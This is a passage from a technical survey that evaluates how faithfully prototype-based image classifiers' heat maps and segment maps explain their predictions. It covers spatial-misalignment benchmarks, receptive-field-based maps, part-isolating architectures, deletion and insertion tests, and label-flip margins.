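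With DINOv3, a recent transformer trained without labels, the correct part had an advantage of only 0.019 in average precision on birds, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Aniraj and colleagues restricted attention so that each part's features were computed only from patches in that part, the advantage rose to 0.070. On faces it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. A bird with a black head often has black wings, but this correlation is present in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them. All seven transformers they tested both ways showed the same pattern.

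This is close to a test of assignment maps, because the parts come from comparing patch features with learned prototypes. It shows that even a segment with the right outline can have features that describe the rest of the object. In chest X-rays, the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the radiologists' outlined area in 53% of cases when the features were ordinary and 62% when they were isolated.

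### An attack from outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the term spatial misalignment for a marked region's dependence on pixels outside it. Their benchmark measures it on every test picture of the bird collection:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity anywhere in the picture.
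2. Enlarge its similarity map and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10% of the values.
3. Change the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, following the gradient in the direction that lowers the prototype's similarity. The pixels inside the box stay the same.
4. Draw the box again and compare the results.

Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.01, and the total change can't exceed 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows clearly visible changes.

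The benchmark has four measures. The change of location is one minus the overlap of the two boxes, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The change of activation is the share of its similarity that the prototype loses. The change of rank is the number of prototypes from other classes that move above it in the ranking. The fourth measure is the change in accuracy. Sacha and colleagues tested four kinds of network with a ResNet-34 backbone, including TesNet, which compares directions instead of distances, and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. The figures are averages over three training runs.

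| Model | Change of location | Change of activation | Change of rank | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |

ProtoPNet's box mostly stayed in place, with an average overlap of 76%, but the similarity behind it fell by almost a quarter. A reader who looked only at the box would miss most of this change.

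The loss of activation is the clearest evidence of misalignment, since the best match lies inside the box, where no pixel changed. Accuracy is harder to interpret. If the strongest prototype matches a woodpecker's head, the attack can alter the wing, and this can change the prediction even if every prototype depends only on its own box. Rank is also harder to interpret, because the prototypes that move above the first one may match areas that the attack changed.

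The activation figures also depend on how each network computes similarity. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that is steep at small distances, so a similarity of 6.5 falls by 23.7% when the squared distance rises from about 0.0014 to 0.007 (with ε = 0.0001). Removing TesNet's special training terms didn't make it less robust, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its good results come from its similarity function. If so, TesNet's features may depend on distant pixels as much as ProtoPNet's do.

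An attack of this kind also searches for the worst case. It shows that distant pixels can change a match, but not how much they contributed to the match in the original photograph.

### Training against misalignment

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training, the first of which is an alignment loss. The program runs each training picture through the network, picks a random prototype of the correct class, and blacks out all of the picture except where that prototype's enlarged similarity map is in its top 10%. It then runs the masked picture through the network and penalizes the difference between the prototype's two similarity maps. The extra run makes training take about 40% longer.

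The second change, masking augmentation, adds almost no overhead. In half of the training pictures, it fills one to six random rectangles with gray or noise, or adds noise to the pixels already there. The table shows the best version of each model.

| Model | Change of location | Change of activation | Change of rank | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, both changes | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
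| TesNet, masking only | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool, both changes | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree, both changes | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

Masking alone cut ProtoPNet's loss of activation from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the strongest alignment loss reduced the loss of activation further, to 1.7%, but erased the gain in accuracy. The same setting lowered ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%, about ten points below the standard version, so the best version of ProtoTree uses a weaker alignment loss. ProtoPool hardly improved.

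On photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's loss of activation fell from 28.4% to 1.3% with no real change in accuracy. Training made the networks resist this attack, but it did not change their theoretical receptive fields, so it doesn't guarantee that the regions are independent of other pixels.

### Marking the whole receptive field

An architecture with small receptive fields can guarantee that a marked region depends only on the pixels it covers. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) objects, much as Wolf and colleagues do, that interpolation ignores how a network is built. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the feature grid, ProtoPNet's class scores would stay the same, but its map would mark the wrong places. Interpolation also produces a smooth map, which can make people think the network computed a score for every pixel.

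PixPNet, the method of Carmichael and colleagues, computes the exact receptive field of every position from the network's layers. The heat map gives each pixel the highest similarity among all the positions whose fields contain it. In a ResNet-34, every field contains every pixel, so the map would color the whole picture evenly, which is correct but useless. PixPNet therefore also needs a backbone with smaller fields, which they get by cutting networks off at an earlier layer.

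The test used bird photographs that weren't cropped to the bird. For the last two columns, a program started with a random picture and restored pixels in the order given by each map. The columns show how many pixels it had to restore before the prototype's similarity returned to its original value.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels restored, PixPNet's map | Pixels restored, enlarged map |
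|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% of the picture | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The restoration test favors PixPNet by design, because restoring a position's entire receptive field must also restore the similarity at that position, whatever the rest of the picture looks like. The poor results of the enlarged maps are more informative. With VGG-13, these maps placed some of the necessary pixels very late in the restoration order, even though the average receptive field covered less than a tenth of the picture.

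Carmichael and colleagues claim that PixPNet is the only network of its kind that truly localizes to object parts. This is reasonable for its smallest receptive fields, which average about 70 by 70 pixels and could cover a bird's head, but hard to accept for a field that covers 70% of the picture. The most accurate version, at 81.8%, has fields that cover the whole picture. The version with the smallest fields is 6.5 points less accurate.

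### Encoding each part separately

Another way to limit which pixels can affect a region is to cut it out before the network processes it. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to find regions, crops a rectangle around each one, and runs every crop through a ResNet-50 separately. It reached 73.0% accuracy on the birds with the best segmentation model but only 60.1% with a different one. ProtoPNet reached 68.6% under the same training conditions, on pictures already cropped to the bird. The gain over ProtoPNet may come from enlarging small details rather than from isolating regions. The rectangles also include some pixels outside the segment.

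Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, apply the idea to vision transformers, where a program can leave out the patches that don't belong to a region. They first audited existing models by running each region that a model's explanation refers to through the transformer without the rest of the image and measuring the accuracy again. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

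| Model | Whole picture | Each region alone | Each region alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The third column exaggerates the problem, because these models had never processed isolated regions. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of PDiscoFormer but not of the other three models, so PDiscoFormer's parts contain enough information to identify most species. Region size also affects accuracy, since ProtoViT's rose to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it their own parts instead.

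In a second test, they replaced pixels with the picture's average color. When they replaced everything except one region, ProtoPNet's evidence for that region changed by 49.0% on average. When they replaced only the region itself, 83.7% of that evidence remained. Most of the evidence credited to the region must therefore have been available elsewhere in the picture.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts, such as head and wing, and runs the patches of each part through the transformer alone. To recover information about how parts fit together, it also processes each of the 15 pairs of parts. The class score is an exact sum of one term per part and one per pair. The term for part k is

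s × (part k's share of the object's area) × (cosine similarity between part k and the class's prototype for it − 1),

where s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0, and a poorer match lowers the score.

IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on the birds, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention. Across birds, aircraft and cars, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. To test faithfulness, Tomczyk and colleagues removed each part from 200 pictures and compared the effect with the contribution the explanation gave for that part. The rank correlation was 0.94, while no competing model exceeded 0.34. In a simpler version of the classifier, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.2%.

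Each term depends only on the patches credited with it as long as the division into parts stays the same. Tomczyk and colleagues make the claim without this condition, but in the formula each part's weight depends on the area of the whole object. If a change near the tail makes the bird's outline 25% larger, the head's share might fall from 20% to 16%, which would shrink its term by a fifth although no patch of the head has changed. IsoPartFormer also draws the borders between parts using ordinary transformer features, so distant pixels could probably shift those borders.

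### Labels that change from a distance

These experiments measured similarities, attributes and class scores rather than k-means labels, so any conclusion about assignment maps is an inference. A label depends on the margin between the nearest prototype, p_c, and the second nearest, pₖ, which is the difference in their squared distances from the feature vector h. If distant pixels change h by a small amount δ, the margin changes by 2(p_c − pₖ) · δ. The label flips when this change is negative and larger in magnitude than the original margin.

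If the prototypes are (4, 3) for a red crown and (0, 3) for a wing, a position with the feature vector (2.1, 3) is labelled "crown" with a margin of 0.8. If a change in a far corner of the image lowers the first entry by 0.15, the margin becomes −0.4 and the label changes to "wing". At a position with the feature vector (3, 3), the same change would lower the margin only from 8 to 6.8. Labels should therefore be fairly stable where one prototype is clearly the nearest, and sensitive to distant pixels where two are almost equally close, as may often happen along the borders between segments. In a vote map, a label change moves a whole vote if the two prototypes belong to different classes.

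Adding earlier layers, as B234 does, should reduce this sensitivity but not remove it. In a ResNet-34, the receptive-field formula gives widths of 179 pixels after the second block, 547 after the third and 899 after the fourth. B234's finest cells are 8 pixels wide, yet even the second-block features of a central cell can depend on 64% of the picture. The third and fourth blocks, whose fields cover the whole picture at every position, carry about 24% of the weight in the distance calculation, enough to decide the assignment when two prototypes are almost equally close. Using the second block alone would narrow the fields further but would probably lower accuracy a lot. When Carmichael and colleagues cut off a ResNet-18 after its second block, its accuracy on the birds was only 57.2%.

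B234's importance map gains nothing from the narrower fields, because its scores all come from the fourth block.

A modified version of Sacha and colleagues' attack could test these inferences. It would change the pixels outside a segment to reduce the margins inside it, rather than to lower a similarity, and the result would be the number of labels that flip. A less adversarial test would paint everything outside the segment gray and check whether the positions inside it keep their labels, although the gray itself could cause some flips.

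## How do these maps fare against gradient and perturbation methods?

It is unknown how maps built directly from k-means labels compare with gradient and perturbation methods. Boubekki and Clemmensen report no deletion, insertion or randomization test of their maps, nor do they mention one in the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They name the computation needed to run k-means on large datasets as the method's main limitation.

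In deletion tests, the enlarged similarity maps of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree did worse than PRP and SmoothGrad, and in one case did little better than random maps. These related methods give some idea of how nearest-prototype maps would do, but how much weight the results deserve depends on how the tests work.

### Deletion, insertion and randomization

A deletion test replaces pixels in order of claimed importance, and its score is the model's average output across the steps. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good.

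A randomization test changes the network instead of the picture, as in the experiment on guided backpropagation. Researchers can randomize the learned weights step by step and redraw the map each time. They can also retrain the network on pictures with random labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes.

Randomizing the linear classifier's weights should change only one of Boubekki and Clemmensen's two maps, the importance map, while randomizing the backbone's weights should change both. Randomizing the whole network at once wouldn't show whether the importance map depends on the classifier or only on the backbone.

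### How the replacement color changes the ranking

Deletion and insertion both have to replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can decide which map scores better. For example, suppose a model takes only two pixels, A and B, and outputs 10 times the brightness of A plus 5 times the brightness of B, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If A is 0.6 and B is 0.9, the output is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5.

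| Order of deletion | Outputs with black | Average | Outputs with gray (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10.5, 4.5, 0 | 5.0 | 10.5, 9.5, 7.5 | 9.2 |
| B first | 10.5, 6, 0 | 5.5 | 10.5, 8.5, 7.5 | 8.8 |

The map that ranks A first scores better when the test replaces parts of the image with black, but worse when it replaces them with gray, because A was already close to gray and replacing it changes little. Integrated gradients would rank A first if measured from a black picture and B first if measured from a gray one, so each version scores better on the test that uses the same color.

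In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for linear models. If the replacement is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion scores. If the test instead adds random noise to a pixel, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores. In the two-pixel model, adding noise to A changes the output by 10 times the noise, whatever A's brightness, so a method gains nothing by taking brightness into account.

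Real networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50. They tried 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including noise, single colors, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to the next, as it did with a vision transformer.

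The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the training set, measured by the distance between their features and those of the nearest training picture. The test therefore mostly rewards maps that quickly bring an unusual picture's features close to those of training pictures. In deletion tests, 80% of the score came from pictures fairly similar to the training set.

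No replacement for the deleted part of an image was good at both removing information and keeping the picture normal. Realistic content can leave the evidence in place. For example, if a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, a program may replace that snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for each network that makes the input to its last layer as close to zero as possible. This balanced the two goals better, although the search for such an image may not find the best one.

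An image whose features are all zero is neutral for a linear classifier, since only the constants remain in the class scores, but it isn't neutral for a nearest-prototype model. A feature vector of zeros is nearest to the shortest prototype, so all 49 positions would vote for the same class. B4 couldn't process such an image, because a vector of length zero can't be scaled to length 1. A plain gray picture has a similar problem, because every position still gets a label and votes. A deletion curve for a vote map therefore ends at the number of votes the replacement produces, which may be well above zero for some classes.

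A map can also get a high insertion score without reflecting how the network made its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built maps by directly maximizing the insertion score. They then looked for the feature channels behind the original prediction by switching channels off one by one until the class probability had halved. With those channels off, the maps for convolutional networks still kept about 79 to 82% of their insertion score, so the restored pixels had evidently led the network to the same answer through other channels. Maps that weren't optimized for the insertion score carry less of this risk, but a high score alone can't rule it out.

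### Enlarged similarity maps against PRP and SmoothGrad

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran deletion tests on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They used the CUB-200 birds and Stanford Cars, a collection of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. For each match between a picture and a prototype, they made three maps: the network's own enlarged map, SmoothGrad times input, and PRP. They then tested each map as follows:

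1. Find the position with the highest similarity to the prototype, and record that similarity.
2. Paint the most important 0.1% of the pixels black, and run the network again.
3. Divide the new similarity at the same position by the original one.
4. Repeat in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the picture, which is about 1,000 pixels, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

Deletion stopped at 2% to keep the pictures from becoming too unusual. A score of 200 means that deletion had no effect, and lower scores are better. For ProtoTree on test pictures of birds, the enlarged maps scored 190, SmoothGrad times input scored 164 and PRP scored 130.

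*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the study, adds maps of random values as a control. It also reports the results as the average share of the similarity that remained, so 190 out of 200 becomes 95%. All figures in the table are for test images.

| Network and pictures | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad times input | PRP | Random map |
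|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% | 97% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 74% | 68% | 70% | 94% |

The enlarged maps ranked last of the three methods in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels they marked did barely more damage than deleting random pixels. The gap was even smaller, 98% against 99%, when Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the maps on the training pictures that supplied ProtoTree's prototypes.

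As with ProtoPFaith, the test may favor maps with scattered pixels. The random maps also mark scattered pixels, and deleting those lowered ProtoTree's similarity by only 2 to 3%, which is some evidence against this. But random pixels are spread over the whole picture, while PRP's may be concentrated near the match. A stricter control would scatter the same number of black pixels at random within the best tile.

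On cropped birds, the three methods have similar scores, probably because even an imprecise map is likely to hit the bird. Results also varied a lot between matches. PRP averaged 65% for ProtoTree with a standard deviation of 34 points, so it must have failed badly on some matches even though it was clearly better on average.

ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's scores aren't comparable. On the training pictures that supplied the prototypes, even random maps reduced ProtoPNet's average similarity on birds to 77%, but left ProtoTree's at 99%. Much of this gap could come from the similarity formulas, because ProtoPNet's uses a logarithm that is extremely steep near a perfect match, where these pictures start. Xu-Darme and colleagues also suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas. With PRP's maps, deleting less than 2% of the picture brought the similarity below 20% for ProtoPNet with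 a ResNet-50. ProtoTree needed about 7%, but so did ProtoPNet with a VGG19, so the backbone also matters.

The tests measure the similarity to one prototype at one position, not the class score. If a photograph shows two red crowns, painting over the better match may sharply lower the similarity there, but the class score would barely change if the second crown kept the prototype's maximum similarity high. Even if the maximum falls, other prototypes may keep the prediction the same. The results therefore show which pixels produced a match, but it would take a separate test to show whether the match affected the prediction.

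Deletion scores help with the disagreement over ProtoTree's apparent reliance on the background. The enlarged maps' poor deletion score is a good reason to distrust their figure of 51.9% for background matches, compared with PRP's 0.5%. However, the method with the better deletion score doesn't always show fewer background matches. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, PRP did better on deletion, but SmoothGrad put fewer matches on the background. With a VGG19, both results were reversed.

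Later work has taken up the criticism. The library of 22 evaluation measures in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses PRP to draw the prototypes of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Xu-Darme and colleagues found PRP about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies.

### KMEx's propagated maps

KMEx replaces a network's classifier with a search for the nearest k-means prototype, so tests of its explanations are more relevant to maps made from nearest-prototype assignments. But Gautam and colleagues tested pixel maps from relevance propagation, not assignment maps or the vote maps of the patch version.

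Gautam and colleagues' first test replaces pixels with white noise, starting with the least relevant, and records the probability of the predicted class. A high average is good because it means that the most relevant pixels were enough to keep the probability up. They call this a test of robustness, but it's an insertion test run backward, so the doubts about insertion apply. They used PRP from the prototype nearest to the picture for KMEx, and propagated the class probability for the original ResNet-34.

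Their second test measures how far a converted model's map differs from the original network's. It propagates the class probability in both models, drops the signs, and rescales each map so that its values add up to one. If aᵢ is the converted model's value at pixel i and bᵢ the original's, the divergence is

divergence = sum over pixels of aᵢ × log(aᵢ / bᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the maps are identical. If the original map is split 50 to 50 between two regions of a picture, a converted map split 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one split 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37.

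The table gives averages over 100 test pictures. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into male and female.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test, original ResNet-34 (higher is better) | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.466 | 0.671 |
| Noise test, KMEx | 0.401 | 0.347 | 0.454 | 0.616 |
| Divergence from the original, KMEx (lower is closer) | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.461 | 0.717 |
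| Divergence from the original, ProtoPNet | 0.749 | 0.896 | 2.598 | 4.785 |

In the noise test, KMEx scored slightly higher than the network it was converted from on digits and clearly lower on faces. These results are consistent with Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that the conversion doesn't make explanations more robust. ProtoPNet scored much higher on digits, at 0.572, but each score depends on how much the model itself is affected by noise, so ProtoPNet's maps aren't necessarily better.

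KMEx's maps also stayed far closer to the original model's than ProtoPNet's did, as expected, because KMEx keeps the original backbone and ProtoPNet trains its own. This result is weaker than it looks, because if propagation through the backbone largely determines the map, the two maps would agree even with the wrong prototypes. Repeating the test with random prototypes would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared backbone. Dropping the signs also weakens the test, because a map of evidence for a class and a map of equally strong evidence against it would have a divergence of zero.

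### Birds with removable parts

The FunnyBirds dataset avoids the problem of replacement colors. It contains 50 classes of computer-drawn birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To delete a part, a program draws the same bird without it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird isn't unusual for the network.

The test sums a map's values within each part and ranks the five parts. It then deletes each part in turn and ranks the parts again by how much the class score fell. The single-deletion score is

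single deletion = 1/2 + (average rank correlation between the two rankings) / 2.

A score of 1 means that the rankings always agree, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated.

In the original FunnyBirds benchmark, ProtoPNet's map consisted of filled boxes, while gradient methods could use their full maps. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) replaced the boxes with the sum of the similarity maps of the class's prototypes, each multiplied by its class weight. In one of the paper's examples, a box covers nearly the whole bird and gives the eyes a large value, while the similarity map gives them none.

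| Measure | Boxes | Summed similarity maps |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Under the single-deletion formula, the gain from 0.75 to 0.83 means the average rank correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.66. Target sensitivity, which tests whether maps distinguish between classes, also improved. The last three measures check whether the parts a map marks as important include all those the network needs. Opłatek and colleagues think the boxes did well on these measures because they mark too many parts. This seems likely, since a map that marked the whole bird would be unlikely to miss a needed part.

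These are corrected figures. In the paper's main text, the single-deletion score rises much more, from 0.24 for boxes to 0.73 for maps. Opłatek and colleagues later found an error in the benchmark's published code, and fixing it raised the score for boxes to 0.75 without any change to the maps. The error affected the score much more than the choice between boxes and maps did. As they say, the correction didn't change the direction of the results, but it removed most of the improvement in single deletion.

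The same maps may work much worse with other backbones. In the experiments before the correction, the single-deletion score was 0.73 with a ResNet-50, 0.48 with a VGG19 and 0.49 with a DenseNet-169. The last two scores correspond to correlations slightly below zero, so those maps did not indicate which parts mattered. Opłatek and colleagues give no corrected figures for these backbones. They compare only two ways of drawing ProtoPNet's maps and do not rerun any gradient or perturbation methods.

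Summing over parts also makes the ranking depend on part size. A map with the same value everywhere would rank the parts by size alone, and it might still score above 0.5 because large parts may well matter more to the network. Its score would be a useful baseline for all the other maps. Summing a similarity map also counts every position, although ProtoPNet's class score uses only each prototype's maximum similarity.

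### ProtoPNet's maps as an answer key

Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used prototype maps to judge gradient and perturbation methods. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, they argue that ProtoPNet's maps can serve as the correct answer because they come from the model's own calculation. They trained three ordinary networks and three ProtoPNets with the same architectures to classify tissue as healthy or cancerous, using PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 microscope images of lymph nodes. They then used ten measures of overlap to compare ProtoPNet's maps with those that eight of these methods produced for the ordinary networks.

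Amorim and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and occlusion generally overlapped most with ProtoPNet's maps. Deconvolution, which maps activations back to the pixels, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly covered pictures, generally overlapped least. But with a ResNet-18, GradientShap, which estimates Shapley values, overlapped least, and with a ResNet-152, deconvolution had a better average rank than SmoothGrad for one of the four prototypes they compared.

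ProtoPNet's maps aren't a sound reference for judging the competing maps, because they explain a different model. Each pair of networks gave the same answer for about 95 to 97% of the pictures, but if the ordinary network used a cell's nucleus and ProtoPNet used its surroundings, a perfect map of the ordinary network would count as wrong. Each reference map also shows the similarity to one prototype, whereas the competing maps explain a class.

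Amorim and colleagues use enlarged maps as the reference for grading SmoothGrad. In a direct test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, however, such maps did worse than SmoothGrad at locating the pixels behind ProtoPNet's own matches.

The overlap may also reflect smoothness more than content. The pictures measure 96 by 96 pixels. If the networks shrink each side 32-fold, as these architectures normally do, each similarity map has nine values before the program enlarges it. The competing maps that most resemble it will therefore tend to be smooth. Amorim and colleagues give smoothness as a possible reason for their results. Repeating the comparison with a blurred version of each competing map would have been a simple check.

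### How much of a good outline comes from training?

The tests so far concern similarity maps and pixel maps. For k-means segmentations, the main evidence comes from Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, who tested how well segments from their clustering method, NAVE, match objects in photographs. They state that NAVE isn't an attribution method, and their test doesn't involve a class score.

They divided each picture into five segments and drew the largest box that fits inside each one. They then picked the segment whose box best matched the true box around an object. The picture counted as a success if the two boxes overlapped by more than 50%. The table gives the success rate on VOC07, the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, and on COCO20k, a subset of another collection of everyday photographs. ViT-S and ViT-B are a small and a larger vision transformer. SLIC groups neighboring pixels of similar color into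 patches called superpixels, without using a network.

| Source of the segments | VOC07 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S trained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-S trained on STL-10 | 44.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-S trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 | 42.7 |
| ViT-S with random weights | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | 44.1 | 48.6 |
| SLIC superpixels | 43.1 | 38.5 |

The untrained network is the most useful control. One of its segments still matched an object in 45.2% of the VOC07 pictures, about as often as with SLIC. Colors and edges are apparently enough to produce many plausible outlines, so a segment that surrounds a woodpecker is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about woodpeckers.

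The other 23.5 points of the trained network's score depend on learned weights, so in this sense NAVE passes a rough randomization test. But on VOC07, ViT-S did no better after training on STL-10 or chest X-rays than with random weights, and ViT-B did no better even after training on ImageNet. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair didn't expect the ViT-B result and suspect that the larger network divides objects into smaller pieces. If so, its segments could accurately reflect its features and still score badly, because segments score higher when they cover whole objects.

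Using the true box to pick the best segment raises NAVE's scores, as the NAVE paper acknowledges. The paper's semantic segmentation experiment gives an idea of how much such help can matter. PiCIE, an older method that groups pixels without labels, classified 50.3% of pixels correctly on a subset of COCO20k, but 69.9% when each of its segments was given the class that fitted best in that picture. NAVE's lead over LOST, an object-finding method, on VOC07 (63.1 against 61.9 with the same type of backbone) calls for the same caution, because LOST has to choose a region without knowing where the object is.

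A method can also outline objects poorly and still capture information about the class. With a ResNet-50, CRAFT's segments matched objects in only 30.5% of the VOC07 pictures, fewer than SLIC's. Yet a random forest trained on CRAFT's patterns reached 57.2% accuracy on the bird photographs, slightly above the network's own 56.8%.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test of k-means maps against other methods would use the same model and output for all of them. Boubekki and Clemmensen's importance map explains the score that the original linear classifier gives a class, so the other methods should explain that same score, before the softmax. A vote map explains a vote count and needs a separate test. Gradient methods would have to be modified for that test. A small change in a pixel usually flips no labels, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere and the map would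 be blank. Occlusion would work, since it only needs the count before and after covering a tile.

The test should delete pixels, because deleting feature vectors would overstate the importance map's accuracy. Setting one position's feature vector to zero lowers the class score by exactly its local score divided by 49. The map on the 7×7 grid would therefore get a perfect result even if the pixels that influence a feature vector lay far outside its tile. Feature deletion could still measure how much segment averaging degrades the map. In the earlier four-position example, the local scores for class A are 6, 0, 0 and 1. Deleting positions in order of these scores takes the total from 7 to 1 and then to 0. The segment map gives the last three positions the same value, so they can be deleted in any order, and in the worst case the total stays at 1 until the last deletion.

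The maps also need to be compared at the same resolution, because SmoothGrad can mark 1,000 separate pixels, while a 7×7 map can only mark whole tiles. A program could average every map within each of the 49 tiles and then delete whole tiles. A second round could use cells of 8 by 8 pixels, the size of B234's finest cells, to test whether the added detail helps. If B234 looks better than the plain class activation map but doesn't beat it in this second round, its sharper outlines give no extra information about the classifier.

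The deletion order also needs a rule for ties. If 14 tiles vote for woodpecker, they all have the same value in the vote map, so the map can't be used to rank them. The simplest solution is to delete all 14 at once and, for each competing map, delete its top 14 tiles. For a segment map, the program would delete one segment at a time and an equal area for each competing map.

Random segments of the same size should serve as controls, because covering a large region usually does more damage than covering a small one. Different controls would test different parts of the map:

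| Control | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the importance values among the segments | The outlines | Whether the values carry information |
| Borrow the assignment map of another picture | Typical sizes and shapes | Whether the outlines suit this picture |
| Use SLIC superpixels of similar size | Outlines based on color | Whether the backbone's features add anything |
| Randomize the classifier's weights | The assignment map | Whether the importance map depends on the classifier |

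In the second and third cases, the program would average the classifier's local scores over the new segments. If borrowed outlines did as well as the picture's own, the k-means labels would only be making the map look tidier.

Finally, the comparison should replace pixels in several ways, such as with black, the average color, blurring and noise, and report the ranking for each. If the best method changes with the replacement, no method is best overall. For a vote map, the comparison should also report the votes that a fully replaced picture receives, since these set the end point of the curve. FunnyBirds would be a good addition because it removes parts without leaving a hole. A vote map fits its protocol easily, because the votes can be summed over each part of the bird. But five parts are too few to test fine detail, so the benchmark can't replace tests on photographs.

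## Which regions are enough to fix the prediction?

Deletion tests don't show whether the marked regions would be enough by themselves. A stricter test is whether a set of positions guarantees the class, whatever feature vectors the other positions contain. For a vote map, we can check this by counting votes, but the result is only as reliable as the labels.

### How far a label is from flipping

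Suppose p is the nearest prototype to a feature vector h, and q is another prototype. The points equally far from p and q form a flat boundary halfway between them. The label changes from p to q when h crosses this boundary, so the smallest change that flips it is the distance from h to the boundary:

smallest change = (‖h − q‖² − ‖h − p‖²) / (2‖p − q‖).

In the four-position example from the vote count, position 4 has the scaled vector (0.447, 0.894) and the label B. Its squared distance is 0.211 to B's prototype (0, 1) and 1.106 to A's prototype (1, 0), and the prototypes are 1.414 apart. The smallest change to the scaled vector that would flip the label is therefore about 0.32. Before scaling, the vector was (1, 2), and flipping its label would take a change of 0.71. An original vector of (0.1, 0.2) would give the same scaled vector, but a change of 0.071 would be enough to flip its label.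 Scaling to unit length therefore makes labels easy to flip where features are weak.

With more than two prototypes, the program computes this distance for every rival and takes the smallest, because the rival nearest to h isn't always the easiest to switch to. If p is (0, 0) and h is (1, 0), a rival at (0, 2) is nearer to h than one at (3.4, 0), but switching to the nearer rival takes a change of 1, while switching to the farther one takes only 0.7.

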